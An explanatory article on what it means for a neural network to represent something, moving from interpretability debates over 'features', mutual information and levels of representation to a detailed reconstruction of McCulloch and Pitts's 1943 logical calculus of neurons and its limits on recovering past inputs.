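# Logical Representation in Neural Networks and What a Learned Representation Should Capture

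## What it means to say that a network represents something

In neuroscience, computer science and the philosophy of mind, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, usually outside the system. A pattern of firing in a rat's brain may stand for the rat's position in a maze, and a list of numbers inside an image classifier may stand for the presence of a dog. The idea that a network of simple units could represent statements about the world goes back at least to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated a neuron's firing as asserting a proposition. Artificial neural networks have made the question of what internal states represent pressing again, because their builders can read every internal number and still not know what, if anything, the numbers stand for.

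Researchers disagree about what a state must do, beyond correlating with a thing, to represent it. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) asked 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers to read short accounts of brain recordings and rate six ways of describing them, including "representing", "carrying information" and "responding". The respondents were unsure which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and they preferred plainly causal descriptions. Favela and Machery took this as grounds for reforming or dropping the concept. Richmond (2023), in a commentary under the same title, replied that this conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. Hesitation over a short vignette is weak evidence against a concept, since the vignette may leave out details a specialist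 would want, but it does suggest that the word "represents" tells readers little on its own.

### Networks and propositions

An artificial neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To compute its output, called its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit receives 2 and 3 over connections with weights 1 and −0.5, the sum is 0.5 and so is the output. If the second input rises to 6, the sum falls to −1 and the output is 0.

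Units sit in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The activations of a layer of 500 units form a vector, or list of 500 numbers. This vector is a point in a 500-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units, such as "unit 12 plus half of unit 40". The simplest case is a single unit.

The weights come from training. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, characterises a network by its architecture, the objective it should maximise and the learning rule that changes its weights. Under the usual rule, backpropagation, errors at the output pass backwards through the layers, and each weight changes to reduce them. Nobody assigns a meaning to the intermediate layers. When Poldrack gave a photograph of a cat in a hat to VGG19, a leading image classifier of 2014, it output a 19% probability of a Siamese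 cat and a 10% probability of a bath towel. Researchers looking for representations want to know things like what the intermediate layers had registered about fur, ears or hats.

The remaining terms come from logic. A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as "the wall is rough". The word "rough" by itself is not a proposition. Logicians build compound propositions using "and", "or" and "not", and a truth table shows whether the compound is true or false for every combination of truth values of its parts.

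| The wall is rough (p) | Food is near (q) | p and q | p or q | not p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

Trained networks sometimes contain recognisable versions of these operations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces one through several layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. One group of units responds to dog heads facing left, a mirrored group responds to dog heads facing right, and later units respond to either. This circuit only approximates an "or", because the two groups also inhibit each other and activations, unlike truth values, come in degrees.

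### Vehicle and content

To say that the left-facing units represent dog heads is to relate a vehicle to its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a city map, an inked line is a vehicle and a street is its content. People who study networks regularly confuse the two because they use the word "feature" for both.

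Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by uncovering their inner mechanisms, use "feature" in two senses. Sometimes they mean a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this confusion, and a forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out both uses within single papers. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, mostly treats features as parts of the network connected by weights, and its glossary equates them with directions, often single neurons. But it also mentions neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are in the photograph. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tends to use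 "feature" for a property of the input, such as the color red or a dog snout, whose presence may make a neuron fire, but elsewhere it also counts curve detectors, which are neurons, as features.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input is a feature, then so is an arbitrary mixture like "cat plus car". Counting only concepts that humans understand would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-folding network, might detect before any chemist did. They provisionally defined features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is "slightly circular".

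Papers still use the word "feature" in different ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as a geometric structure in activation space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits, all of which are vehicles, among the things the word can refer to.

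Naming a representation's vehicle (the part of the network that carries it) after its content (what it represents) can mislead. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train to break activations down into parts they can interpret one at a time. "The coffee feature" is a harmless label for such a unit unless someone infers from it that the network represents coffee there. A unit that also activates on coffins may be tracking the letters the two words share.

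Distinguishing the terms lets Williams and colleagues ask two separate research questions. The first, about content, is whether a language model represents facts about real things or only the distribution of words in text. The second, about vehicles, is whether it does so with single neurons or with directions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reserves "feature" for the content, which is clearer. One reader of the forum post thought the ambiguity fairly mild and pointed out a subtler one. Researchers identify some features by their statistical properties and others by their effect on the whole computation, and these need not be the same features. Accounts of representation are divided in the same way, between what a state correlates with and what it does.

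### Measuring what a state carries

The correlational side has an exact measure, mutual information. It builds on entropy, the average surprise of learning a variable's value. In bits, the entropy of X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which comes to 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average surprise that X still holds for someone who already knows Y. Mutual information is the difference:

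I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Yetman illustrates mutual information with smoke (X) and fire (Y). In an example with invented numbers, fire burns in a valley on half of all days, and smoke is visible on 90% of the days with fire and 10% of the days without. Smoke is then visible on half of all days, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know whether there is a fire, the odds of smoke are 90–10 one way or the other, so the remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is about 0.47 bits and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If smoke were independent of fire, H(X|Y) would equal H(X) and the mutual information would be zero.

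Mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Representation is different, since a city does not represent a map of it. Mutual information also does not depend on which value of one variable goes with which value of the other. In a valley where smoke appeared on 10% of the days with fire and 90% of the days without, it would again be 0.53 bits.

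### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four aspects of representation. A state may carry information, meaning that it depends statistically on something in the world. The information may be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, one that later stages of processing can read. And the system may actually use it, so that the state affects later processing. A state can have some of these aspects without the others. For example, the retina's output contains useful information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a good deal of further processing.

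Baker and colleagues use the four aspects to define three levels at which researchers use the concept. Level 1 treats representations as information, Level 2 as information that a system could use, and Level 3 as states that it does use. Their running example is a rat in a maze whose brain registers the texture of the walls. *Neuronal Activity in Rat Barrel Cortex Underlying Texture Discrimination* (von Heimendahl, Itskov and colleagues, 2007) describes a real experiment that makes this example more concrete. Rats reached across a gap under infrared light, which left them no visual cues, and touched a plate with their whiskers. The plate was rough or smooth, and its texture determined which action would earn a drink of water. Meanwhile, electrodes recorded from barrel cortex, the brain area that receives signals from the whiskers.

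Clusters of neurons there fired about 10% faster on contact with the rough plate. In the last 75 milliseconds before a correct choice, the average cluster carried 0.03 bits of information about the texture, out of the 1 bit that perfect identification requires. At Level 1 that is enough. The firing depends on the texture, the dependence is no accident, and so the firing represents the texture, however faintly. (The rats, who chose correctly on 88% of trials, presumably pooled many such clusters: their choices carried 0.46 bits.)

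At Level 2, the answer depends on the task. Wall texture normally makes no difference to a rat that only has to find food in a maze, so the same firing would carry useless information. The information would become useful if the rat needed a place to climb out, and it was useful in the experiment, where texture marked the way to water. The format also looks usable. Von Heimendahl and colleagues recovered their 0.03 bits just by checking whether a cluster's spike count was above or below its median, and it is hard to think of a simpler decoder. The standard test in both neuroscience and machine learning, linear decodability, is nearly as simple: whether a weighted sum of activations can tell the cases apart. A positive result shows only that a later stage could read the information.

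Level 3 requires some later stage to use the signal. On trials where the rat chose wrongly, the pattern reversed, and firing before the choice was higher for the smooth plate. This is a clue that the signal is used, but it is only a correlation. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment that von Heimendahl and colleagues cite, in which rats with lesions of barrel cortex lost the skill and began feeling the surfaces with their forepaws. But a lesion removes everything the area does, so it shows that the rat needs barrel cortex and leaves open whether firing rate carries the information the rat uses. Baker and colleagues count such imprecise interventions among the main difficulties of working at Level 3 in brains.

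### Why information alone cannot be wrong

The rats' mistakes also show that Level 1 leaves out misrepresentation. High-speed film suggested that when a rat took the rough plate for the smooth one, its whiskers had touched the plate too little, so firing stayed low. Level 1 provides no basis for the natural description, that the cortex misrepresented a rough plate as smooth. Low firing correlates both with smooth plates and with rough plates that the whiskers barely touched, so at Level 1 it represents "smooth, or rough and barely touched", which was true on the failed trial. One can reinterpret any apparent error as correct by broadening the content in this way. Baker and colleagues make the same argument with electrical outlets that look like faces. If a brain area responds alike to faces and to such outlets, then by the standard of information it correctly represents "face or face-like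 object".

Their other example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for a cup that is on the right. The visual system carries as much information about the cup as it would without the glasses, just as the valley with reversed smoke carried the same 0.53 bits. Mutual information measures how strongly brain states and cup positions are related, so it is the same whether the correspondence between them is correct or reversed.

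A state can be wrong only relative to a standard, which the other levels supply. At Level 2 the standard is the task. The rat needs to tell rough plates from smooth ones, so a state that lumps them together fails the task. At Level 3, a state misrepresents a rough plate if it has the effect that would have suited a smooth one. Poldrack argues that error is easy to identify in artificial networks because their designers know the training objective. If an imperceptible change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier answer "gibbon", the classifier is wrong by its training objective, and there is no need to suppose that its answer means "gibbon or doctored panda". This argument works for the output, but the contents in doubt are those of units in the middle layers, where it helps less because the designers specified no correct answer.

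### Where machine learning stands

Machine learning researchers nonetheless mostly use "representation" in the Level 1 sense. A hidden layer's activations are a function of the input by construction, so they count as a representation of it without any test. The glossary of *Zoom In*, for example, defines a representation as the vector space formed by the activations of all the neurons in a layer. This permissive usage helps engineers, who can ask how much task-relevant information a layer retains, or whether one layer is better than another, without first settling what really represents what. Yetman objects that any causal intermediary between input and output then qualifies, and that the claim "language models have representations" becomes trivial. Yetman's own account is close to Level 3. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that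 information and thereby behaves robustly with respect to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Interpretability research has been moving in the same direction, helped by experimenters' ability to alter any activation in an artificial network and observe the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature as having to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. *Representation with a capital 'R'* urges researchers who compare networks with brains to make a similar shift, from mere encoding to functional use.

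Baker and colleagues decline to rank the levels, and Level 3 does have limits. Someone who has learned a foreign phrase by sound alone stores a pattern that does nothing yet but will matter once they learn the language, and a strict test of use would miss it. Showing that a pattern is used also doesn't settle what it represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that small moving dark spots excite a region of the frog's brain that triggers its strike, but they still argue over whether the region represents food or small moving objects, which is a question for theories of content.

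At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at what level they think about representation and at what level they publish. In this small, informal poll, some people thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody did the reverse. A published claim may therefore rest on evidence that activity carries information, while its author means that the system uses that information. Suppose someone reports that a language model represents the idea of a river. They may mean that certain activations differ between texts about rivers and other texts, that a simple decoder could use those activations to pick out the river texts, or that the model relies on them when it writes about rivers. Each claim can be true while the next is false, so the word "represents" leaves unclear which one the speaker means and which one the evidence supports.

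## How McCulloch and Pitts turned neurons into propositions

McCulloch and Pitts held that a neuron's firing stands for a proposition about whatever made the neuron fire. McCulloch had been working towards this idea since the early 1920s, at first without reference to neurons. In a lecture on his own intellectual history, *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It* (1960), he recalled that in 1923 he gave up on a logic of transitive verbs and turned to the logic of propositions. As a psychologist, he wanted a unit of mental life simple enough to treat with that logic, and he called it the "psychon".

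McCulloch conceived of the psychon as the smallest possible mental event. He compared it to the atom in chemistry and the gene in genetics, but *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) points out that he described it as something that happens, not an enduring object. A psychon either happened or didn't, and it happened only if its cause had happened. Its occurrence therefore implied its cause, and it "proposed" that cause to later psychons. Several psychons could also combine into the equivalent of a more complicated proposition about earlier events.

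McCulloch needed a neural event to imply its cause, whereas people usually reason from cause to effect. The ring of a doorbell, for example, implies that someone pressed the button. The event can then serve as a report of its cause, but the report is only as specific as the wiring allows. If a short circuit can also ring the bell, the ring implies only that someone pressed the button or the wires touched.

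In 1929 it occurred to McCulloch that nerve impulses might be such events. A neuron either produces an impulse or stays at rest, which physiologists called the "all-or-none" law, and impulses from several neurons converge on the next. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, cautions that the only known records of the psychon project are passages in McCulloch's later autobiographical essays, so its early form is hard to reconstruct. By McCulloch's account, he lacked a workable notion of inhibition and the mathematics for closed loops of neurons. Pitts, who was eighteen when they met, supplied the mathematics. He had studied logic with Rudolf Carnap and worked with Nicolas Rashevsky's group of mathematical biologists in Chicago without earning a degree.

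McCulloch and Pitts introduced the central idea in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), where they wrote that one of them had come to regard a neuron's response as "factually equivalent to a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus". An adequate stimulus is a condition sufficient to make the neuron fire. For a receptor in the skin, it might be a drop in temperature. For a neuron further in, it is a pattern of firing among the neurons that connect to it. If neuron C fires exactly when A and B have both just fired, then C's firing amounts to the proposition "A and B both just fired". If A's firing stands for a rough wall and B's for nearby food, C's stands for "the wall was rough and food was near".

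### Five assumptions and one rule

The theory rests on five assumptions about neurons:

1. A neuron fires fully or not at all.
2. To fire, it needs a fixed number of excited synapses within a very short window. The number does not depend on the neuron's past activity or on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop the neuron from firing at that moment.
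5. The structure of the net does not change.

Together these turn a nervous system into a kind of clockwork. Time advances in steps of one synaptic delay, and all the neurons keep to the same beat. The mathematician Stephen Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, stated the resulting rule most cleanly. A neuron fires at time t if at least a certain number of its excitatory endings, and none of its inhibitory endings, come from neurons that fired at time t−1. Writing 1 for firing and 0 for silence, e for the excitatory inputs, i for the inhibitory ones and θ for the threshold, which is at least 1:

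x(t) = 1 if e₁(t−1) + … + eₘ(t−1) ≥ θ and every i(t−1) = 0; otherwise x(t) = 0

(McCulloch and Pitts required excitation to exceed the threshold, where Kleene lets it equal the threshold. This shifts every threshold by one and changes nothing else.)

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons do not behave like this. Their paper begins with physiology that conflicts with the list, such as a neuron's excitability, which drops and recovers after each impulse. They argued that the discrepancies were harmless, because for a net obeying certain other laws there is a net obeying these laws that gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. For example, they proved that nets can produce the same set of behaviours whether an inhibitory synapse blocks a neuron outright or only raises its threshold by one.

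Piccinini considers the assumption about delay crucial. Rashevsky's group had described frequencies of impulses with differential equations. When impulses occur in equal time steps, each pattern of impulses is a function of earlier patterns, and logic can describe it. Kleene noticed another tacit assumption, that neurons never malfunction. McCulloch, a psychiatrist, had left malfunctions out on purpose because, as he explained in a letter that Piccinini quotes, they lead "rather to a theory of error than a theory of knowledge".

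### Building "and", "or" and "and not"

Four small circuits are enough to start with. Each has a single output neuron, which fires one step after its inputs.

| Output fires at time t if, at t−1, | Excitatory inputs | Inhibitory inputs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fired | A | none | 1 |
| A and B both fired | A, B | none | 2 |
| A or B (or both) fired | A, B | none | 1 |
| A fired and B did not | A | B | 1 |

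The circuit in the first row passes a signal on unchanged, which is useful for delaying it. Two in a row delay A's signal by two steps. Engineers would now call circuits like these logic gates, and the mathematician John von Neumann adopted the technique when he described the design of digital computers. Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, therefore treat the 1943 paper as the common origin of digital computers and neural networks.

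Unlike these neurons, the units of modern networks have weights. A weighted threshold unit with inputs A and B fires if w₁A + w₂B ≥ θ, and a negative weight represents inhibition. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) stresses that this is not quite the 1943 rule. Under that rule, a unit with threshold 1, three active excitatory inputs and one active inhibitory input stays silent. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1, the sum is 2 and the unit fires. To reproduce the veto, the negative weight must be large enough to cancel all the excitation, such as −3 in this case. A weighted unit can therefore copy any McCulloch–Pitts neuron, so a single McCulloch–Pitts neuron cannot compute anything that a single weighted unit cannot.

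### A proposition that needs more than one unit

One such impossibility is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Suppose a single weighted unit could compute it. The four possible inputs would then impose four conditions:

- Neither input is on, and the unit must stay silent: 0 < θ.
- Only A is on, and the unit must fire: w₁ ≥ θ.
- Only B is on, and the unit must fire: w₂ ≥ θ.
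- Both are on, and the unit must stay silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two conditions for firing gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold can work.

Geometrically, the four input combinations are the corners of a square, and a weighted unit draws a straight line across the square and fires for the corners on one side. XOR is true at two diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two. The only other two-input truth table with this problem is XOR's complement, "A if and only if B". *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes that a single threshold unit can compute the remaining fourteen of the sixteen.

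A net with two stages can compute XOR, because "exactly one" means "at least one, and not both". In the first stage, an "or" unit and an "and" unit both receive A and B. In the second, the "or" unit excites an output unit and the "and" unit inhibits it. If only A fires at time 0, the "or" unit fires at time 1 and the output unit at time 2. If A and B both fire at time 0, both first-stage units fire at time 1, and the "and" unit prevents the output unit from firing. If neither A nor B fires, none of the other units fire.

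The timing has to be right as well as the logic. An extra relay between the "and" unit and the output would make the veto arrive one step after the excitation, so the output would fire when both inputs were on. Dehghani notes that branches that meet again need matching delays to refer to the same moment. Nets that implement logically equivalent formulas can therefore differ in speed and size.

### From nets to formulas and back

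McCulloch and Pitts set out to calculate what any given net does, and to find a net that behaves in a specified way, if one exists. They solved both problems with three theorems for nets without "circles", their word for closed loops of connections. A loop can keep activity going indefinitely, which makes the mathematics much harder. They wrote N₃(t) for "neuron 3 fires at time t" and expressed everything in terms of the input neurons, which receive no connections from the rest of the net.

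According to Theorem I, every loop-free net has a logical description. For each neuron there is a formula about the earlier firing of the input neurons that is true exactly when that neuron fires. To find it, one writes the firing rule for the neuron as a formula about its immediate predecessors, replaces each predecessor with its own formula, and carries on. Without loops every path leads back to the inputs, so the process ends. For the output X of the XOR net, with "or" unit O and "and" unit D, it takes two lines:

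X(t) = O(t−1) and not D(t−1)

X(t) = [A(t−2) or B(t−2)] and not [A(t−2) and B(t−2)]

Theorem II is the converse. For any formula built from statements about the inputs using only "one step earlier", "or", "and" and "and not", there is a loop-free net that realises it. Each of the four operations has its own small circuit, so one can assemble the net from the innermost brackets outwards, adding relays where the delays need matching. The theorem allows the answer to arrive a few steps late, and indefinitely many different nets can realise the same formula.

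Ordinary logic also uses plain "not", "if … then" and "if and only if". By Theorem III, a formula containing them has a loop-free net exactly when the formula is false if all its elementary parts are false. XOR meets this condition because it is false when neither input is on. "Not A" fails because it is true when A is false. "If A then B" also fails, because logicians count it as true when A and B are both false.

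The restriction comes from the firing rule. A neuron whose threshold is at least 1 needs something to excite it, so, as Kleene put it, firing can only spread through a net and never originate inside it. If the inputs have all been silent for the whole period that a formula refers to, the neurons they feed are silent too, and so on up to the output. No neuron in such a net can fire to signal that nothing has happened, which excludes eight of the sixteen truth tables on two inputs.

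There are ways to represent negation despite this restriction. Dehghani builds "not A" by adding a source that fires at every step and letting A inhibit the neuron it excites. This technically respects Theorem III, because the neuron's proposition is now "the source fired and A did not", which is false when both are silent. A modern weighted unit does much the same when its threshold is zero or negative, since it then fires with no input. Kleene instead built a neuron for the opposite proposition and let its silence stand for the original one. A neuron's failure to fire would then represent "nothing touched the skin". This works in a theory without malfunctions, but in an animal a dead neuron would also be silent.

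Kleene also illustrated the theorem with a recipe for building a network that detects a given event. Two input neurons observed over three moments give six yes-or-no facts, so there are 64 possible histories. To detect an event, such as "input 2 fired twice in a row", one lists the histories in which it occurs and gives each its own unit. An input firing excites the unit if it is part of that history and inhibits the unit if the history has silence at that point. The unit's threshold equals the number of firings in its history. A final "or" unit fires if any of these units fires. The recipe fails only for the history in which nothing fires, because its unit would have no excitatory inputs.

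The recipe is also wasteful. One of Kleene's examples has a short formula that mentions a single input neuron, yet the recipe would require 40 history units. Dehghani adds that the number of units can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorems guarantee that a net exists, but not that it would fit in a brain.

### Feeling heat from a cold object

McCulloch and Pitts demonstrated the method on an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, they wrote, the person feels only cold, "with no preliminary warmth, however transient". Let neuron 1 be a heat receptor and neuron 2 a cold receptor, and let neurons 3 and 4 be those whose activity goes with sensations of heat and cold. For simplicity they let "a moment" be one time step and "longer" be two. Their formulas were:

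N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

In words, the heat unit fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cold unit fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. Both formulas are false when all their parts are false, so a net that realizes them must exist.

The network needs two extra neurons. Neuron a relays the signal from the cold receptor, neuron 2, so Nₐ(t) = N₂(t−1). Neuron b is excited by a and inhibited directly by the cold receptor, so it fires when the receptor was active two steps ago and inactive one step ago. The heat unit computes the "or" of neurons 1 and b, and the cold unit computes the "and" of neurons a and 2. Substituting backwards, as in Theorem I, recovers the two formulas.

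Suppose the cold object touches the skin at time 0 only. At time 3 the heat unit's formula asks for N₂(0) and not N₂(1), which is true, so it fires. The cold unit needs two consecutive steps of cold and never fires. If the object touches the skin at times 0 and 1, the outcome is different:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold at time 0 only** | | | | | |
| Cold receptor (N₂) | fires | – | – | – | – |
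| Heat unit (N₃) | – | – | – | fires | – |
| Cold unit (N₄) | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Cold at times 0 and 1** | | | | | |
| Cold receptor (N₂) | fires | fires | – | – | – |
| Heat unit (N₃) | – | – | – | – | fires |
| Cold unit (N₄) | – | – | fires | – | – |

With the longer contact, the cold unit fires at time 2 with no warmth before it, as the description requires. But the heat unit fires at time 4, because the cold receptor was active at time 1 and inactive at time 2. The heat unit fires once after every period of cold, however long, three steps after the last cold moment. This contradicts the claim that the person feels only cold. Adding "and not N₂(t−4)" inside the square brackets fixes the problem, because cold then triggers the heat unit only when it lasts a single time step. The longer formula still passes the test of Theorem III, so a net exists for it too.

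The slip does not affect the theorems, and Piccinini points out that McCulloch and Pitts were offering a possible mechanism for the illusion, not the actual one. They said themselves that other assumptions about the receptors would have led to other nets. They concluded that the correspondence between perception and the "external world" depends on the specific structure of the net between them. The same touch of cold would produce a different sensation, or none, if the connections were different.

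### Logical form and content

The illusion poses a difficulty for the idea that a neuron's firing is a proposition about its adequate stimulus. Theorem I gives the heat unit's adequate stimulus as heat one step ago, or cold three steps ago but not two steps ago. That proposition is true when a cold object briefly touches the skin, so the case is an illusion only if the unit's firing means heat alone. Nothing in the wiring gives it that meaning. McCulloch and Pitts stipulated that the unit's activity "implies a sensation" of heat. Baker and colleagues' example of a brain area that responds to faces and to face-like outlets raises the same difficulty.

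Piccinini finds a gap in this argument. On his reading, McCulloch and Pitts simplified neurons until they could map logical inferences onto impulses, then assumed that impulses have propositional content. They seem to have thought that the simplification justified the assumption, which he calls "dubious at best". McCulloch certainly believed that impulses have such content, writing in a 1943 letter that neuronal activity is related to the world outside the organism as a proposition is related to what it proposes. Dehghani more cautiously treats the propositions as an analyst's way of describing the net, which leaves open what the animal represents.

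The heat net supports the cautious reading. If the cold receptor were replaced with one that responds to vinegar, the same formula for neuron 4 would still be true, although neuron 4's firing would have nothing to do with temperature. If the firing of the input neurons has content, the formulas determine how those contents combine at every later neuron, but the content of the inputs has to come from outside the calculus.

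### A circuit that someone must design

Building a net by these methods requires having the formula first. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1951) concluded from McCulloch and Pitts's result that a suitable finite net can do whatever people can put completely and unambiguously into words, although this is too strong for tasks that need unlimited memory. He doubted that people can put everything into words. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. The description gets longer and its boundaries vaguer when it must also cover triangles with curved sides, incomplete sides, or only shading and no outline, and triangles are a tiny part of what people recognise by visual analogy. He suspected that the simplest description of that ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself, in which case nobody could write down the formula and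 then build the net.

A net that learned from examples would not need the formula in advance, but the calculus has no rule for learning, since its fifth assumption fixes the structure of the net. McCulloch and Pitts did discuss learning. They imagined a connection that has no effect until it is active while the neuron it leads to is also firing, after which it works normally. For example, if a bell rings while an animal is salivating over food, the bell alone can later make it salivate. Their Theorem VII states that a fixed net with a loop can replace such a connection, because activity going round the loop preserves the fact that the two events once coincided. They added that this was a formal equivalence and that they did not believe learning actually works this way. The fixed net also has to contain, from the start, a loop for every coincidence it might need to record. The theorem describes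 the effect of one kind of learning but does not explain how a net with the wrong connections could acquire the right ones.

That took decades. Dehghani traces the sequence from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. In 1958, Rosenblatt described networks whose connections adapt through reinforcement. Later work established an error-correction procedure that always finds suitable weights for a single unit after finitely many corrections, if such weights exist. None exist for XOR, so no procedure for one unit could succeed. The two-stage net can compute XOR, but when its output is wrong, the error alone does not show which of the earlier units should change. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation the standard solution to this problem.

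## What a logical network can and cannot recover about the world

McCulloch wanted a neuron's firing to imply whatever had caused it. But in "Consequences", the closing section of the 1943 paper, he and Pitts concluded that a brain cannot fully reconstruct its own past or the stimuli that reached it. The state of a net is the pattern of firing across all its neurons at one moment. Given the state and the wiring, anyone can compute what the net's inner neurons will do next. Working backwards is harder, because several different states can lead to the same next state. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that causality had not been so "irreciprocal" in any science except statistics.

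### Many inputs, one output

McCulloch and Pitts blamed "disjunctive relations", connections through which any one of several causes is enough. The simplest is an "or" unit with inputs A and B. Suppose that each input fires half the time, independently of the other. There are then four equally likely cases, and it takes 2 bits to specify which one occurred. The unit is silent in only one of them, so its silence settles the matter. Its firing leaves three equally likely cases, an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. On average the remaining uncertainty is:

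H(A, B | output) = ¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 1.19 bits

The output therefore carries about 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits of the original 2. A later unit that receives only this output cannot recover the rest.

"And" units lose just as much, since they are silent in three of the four cases. Piccinini remarks that one can work out a net's past inputs if it contains no disjunctive connections. That is right only if one counts silence too: an "and" unit's silence means that A was silent or B was. How much gets through depends on which units are available together:

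| Units that an observer can see | Patterns they can show | Information about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| "or" unit | 2 | 0.81 bits |
| "and" unit | 2 | 0.81 bits |
| output of the XOR net | 2 | 1 bit |
| "or" unit and "and" unit | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| one relay for A and one for B | 4 | 2 bits |

The relays in the last row are an exception to one of McCulloch and Pitts's stronger statements, that no activity in the net fully determines the actual inputs. Earlier in the paper they considered special nets whose present activity determines the whole past, so the statement must be about brains. They assume that brains have many converging connections, which is reasonable. Inputs also converge on modern artificial units, and a ReLU unit loses further information because it outputs zero for every negative sum.

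A net can also lose information about its earlier activity. Dehghani describes three units with no outside input. At each step unit 1 copies unit 2, unit 2 copies unit 3, and unit 3 fires if unit 1 has just fired and unit 2 has not. The net can start in any of eight states. After one step only six are possible, after two steps five, and after three steps four. In one of those four all the units are silent, and in the other three a single pulse circulates through the units. The net loses no more information after that, but someone who observes the pulse cannot tell whether one, two or three units were firing at the start.

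### Loops and lost dates

Loops of connections, McCulloch and Pitts's "circles", gave them a second reason. Consider a unit M with threshold 1, which receives excitation from an input neuron N and from itself:

M(t) = N(t−1) or M(t−1)

Once N has fired, M fires at every later step. If M was silent at the start, its firing is equivalent to the proposition "N fired at some time". M's firing doesn't show when N fired or how many times.

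After ten moments of input there are 1,024 possible histories of N. M is silent only if N never fired, so M's firing leaves the other 1,023 histories possible. If N fires on half of all steps, M's state carries only about 0.01 of the 10 bits in the history. M's state is much more informative when N fires rarely, and it carries a full bit if there is an even chance that N has fired at all.

Some loops do not make reference indefinite in this way. Kleene describes a unit that starts out firing and keeps firing only while both it and N have just fired. If it is still firing after ten moments, N fired at all ten, so the history is completely known. The date is left open only when the unit is silent, because N could have missed any of the ten moments.

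Both units depend on their starting state. Kleene pointed out that if past time were infinite, M might have been exciting itself forever without N ever having fired. He therefore gave his nets a first moment and a specified starting state, and he made up a story to show what happens without them. The Tuvian Navy orders robots that should abandon ship if they have smelled no rat for three hours and then see land. The engineers connect the batteries in the harbour, and three moments later every robot goes overboard. A net that has just been switched on contains no trace of a rat, just like one that has run for three hours without smelling one. Kleene called such false firings "hallucinations". He concluded that without some special arrangement at the start, an organism could not tell a long absence of stimulation from having only recently come into existence.

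### Why the loss is useful

McCulloch and Pitts concluded that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time". The spatial limit arises because, when several neurons connect to the same one, we cannot tell which of them made it fire. The temporal limit arises because, when activity circulates in a loop, we cannot tell when it began. They wrote that this ignorance is "the counterpart of the abstraction which renders our knowledge useful".

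McCulloch explained in a 1942 letter, which Piccinini quotes, that a neuron's response is an abstraction from all the energy that reaches the sense organs if it depends on a selection from that energy. For example, the InceptionV1 units that respond to dog heads facing either way can represent dog heads in general only because they do not distinguish heads facing left from heads facing right.

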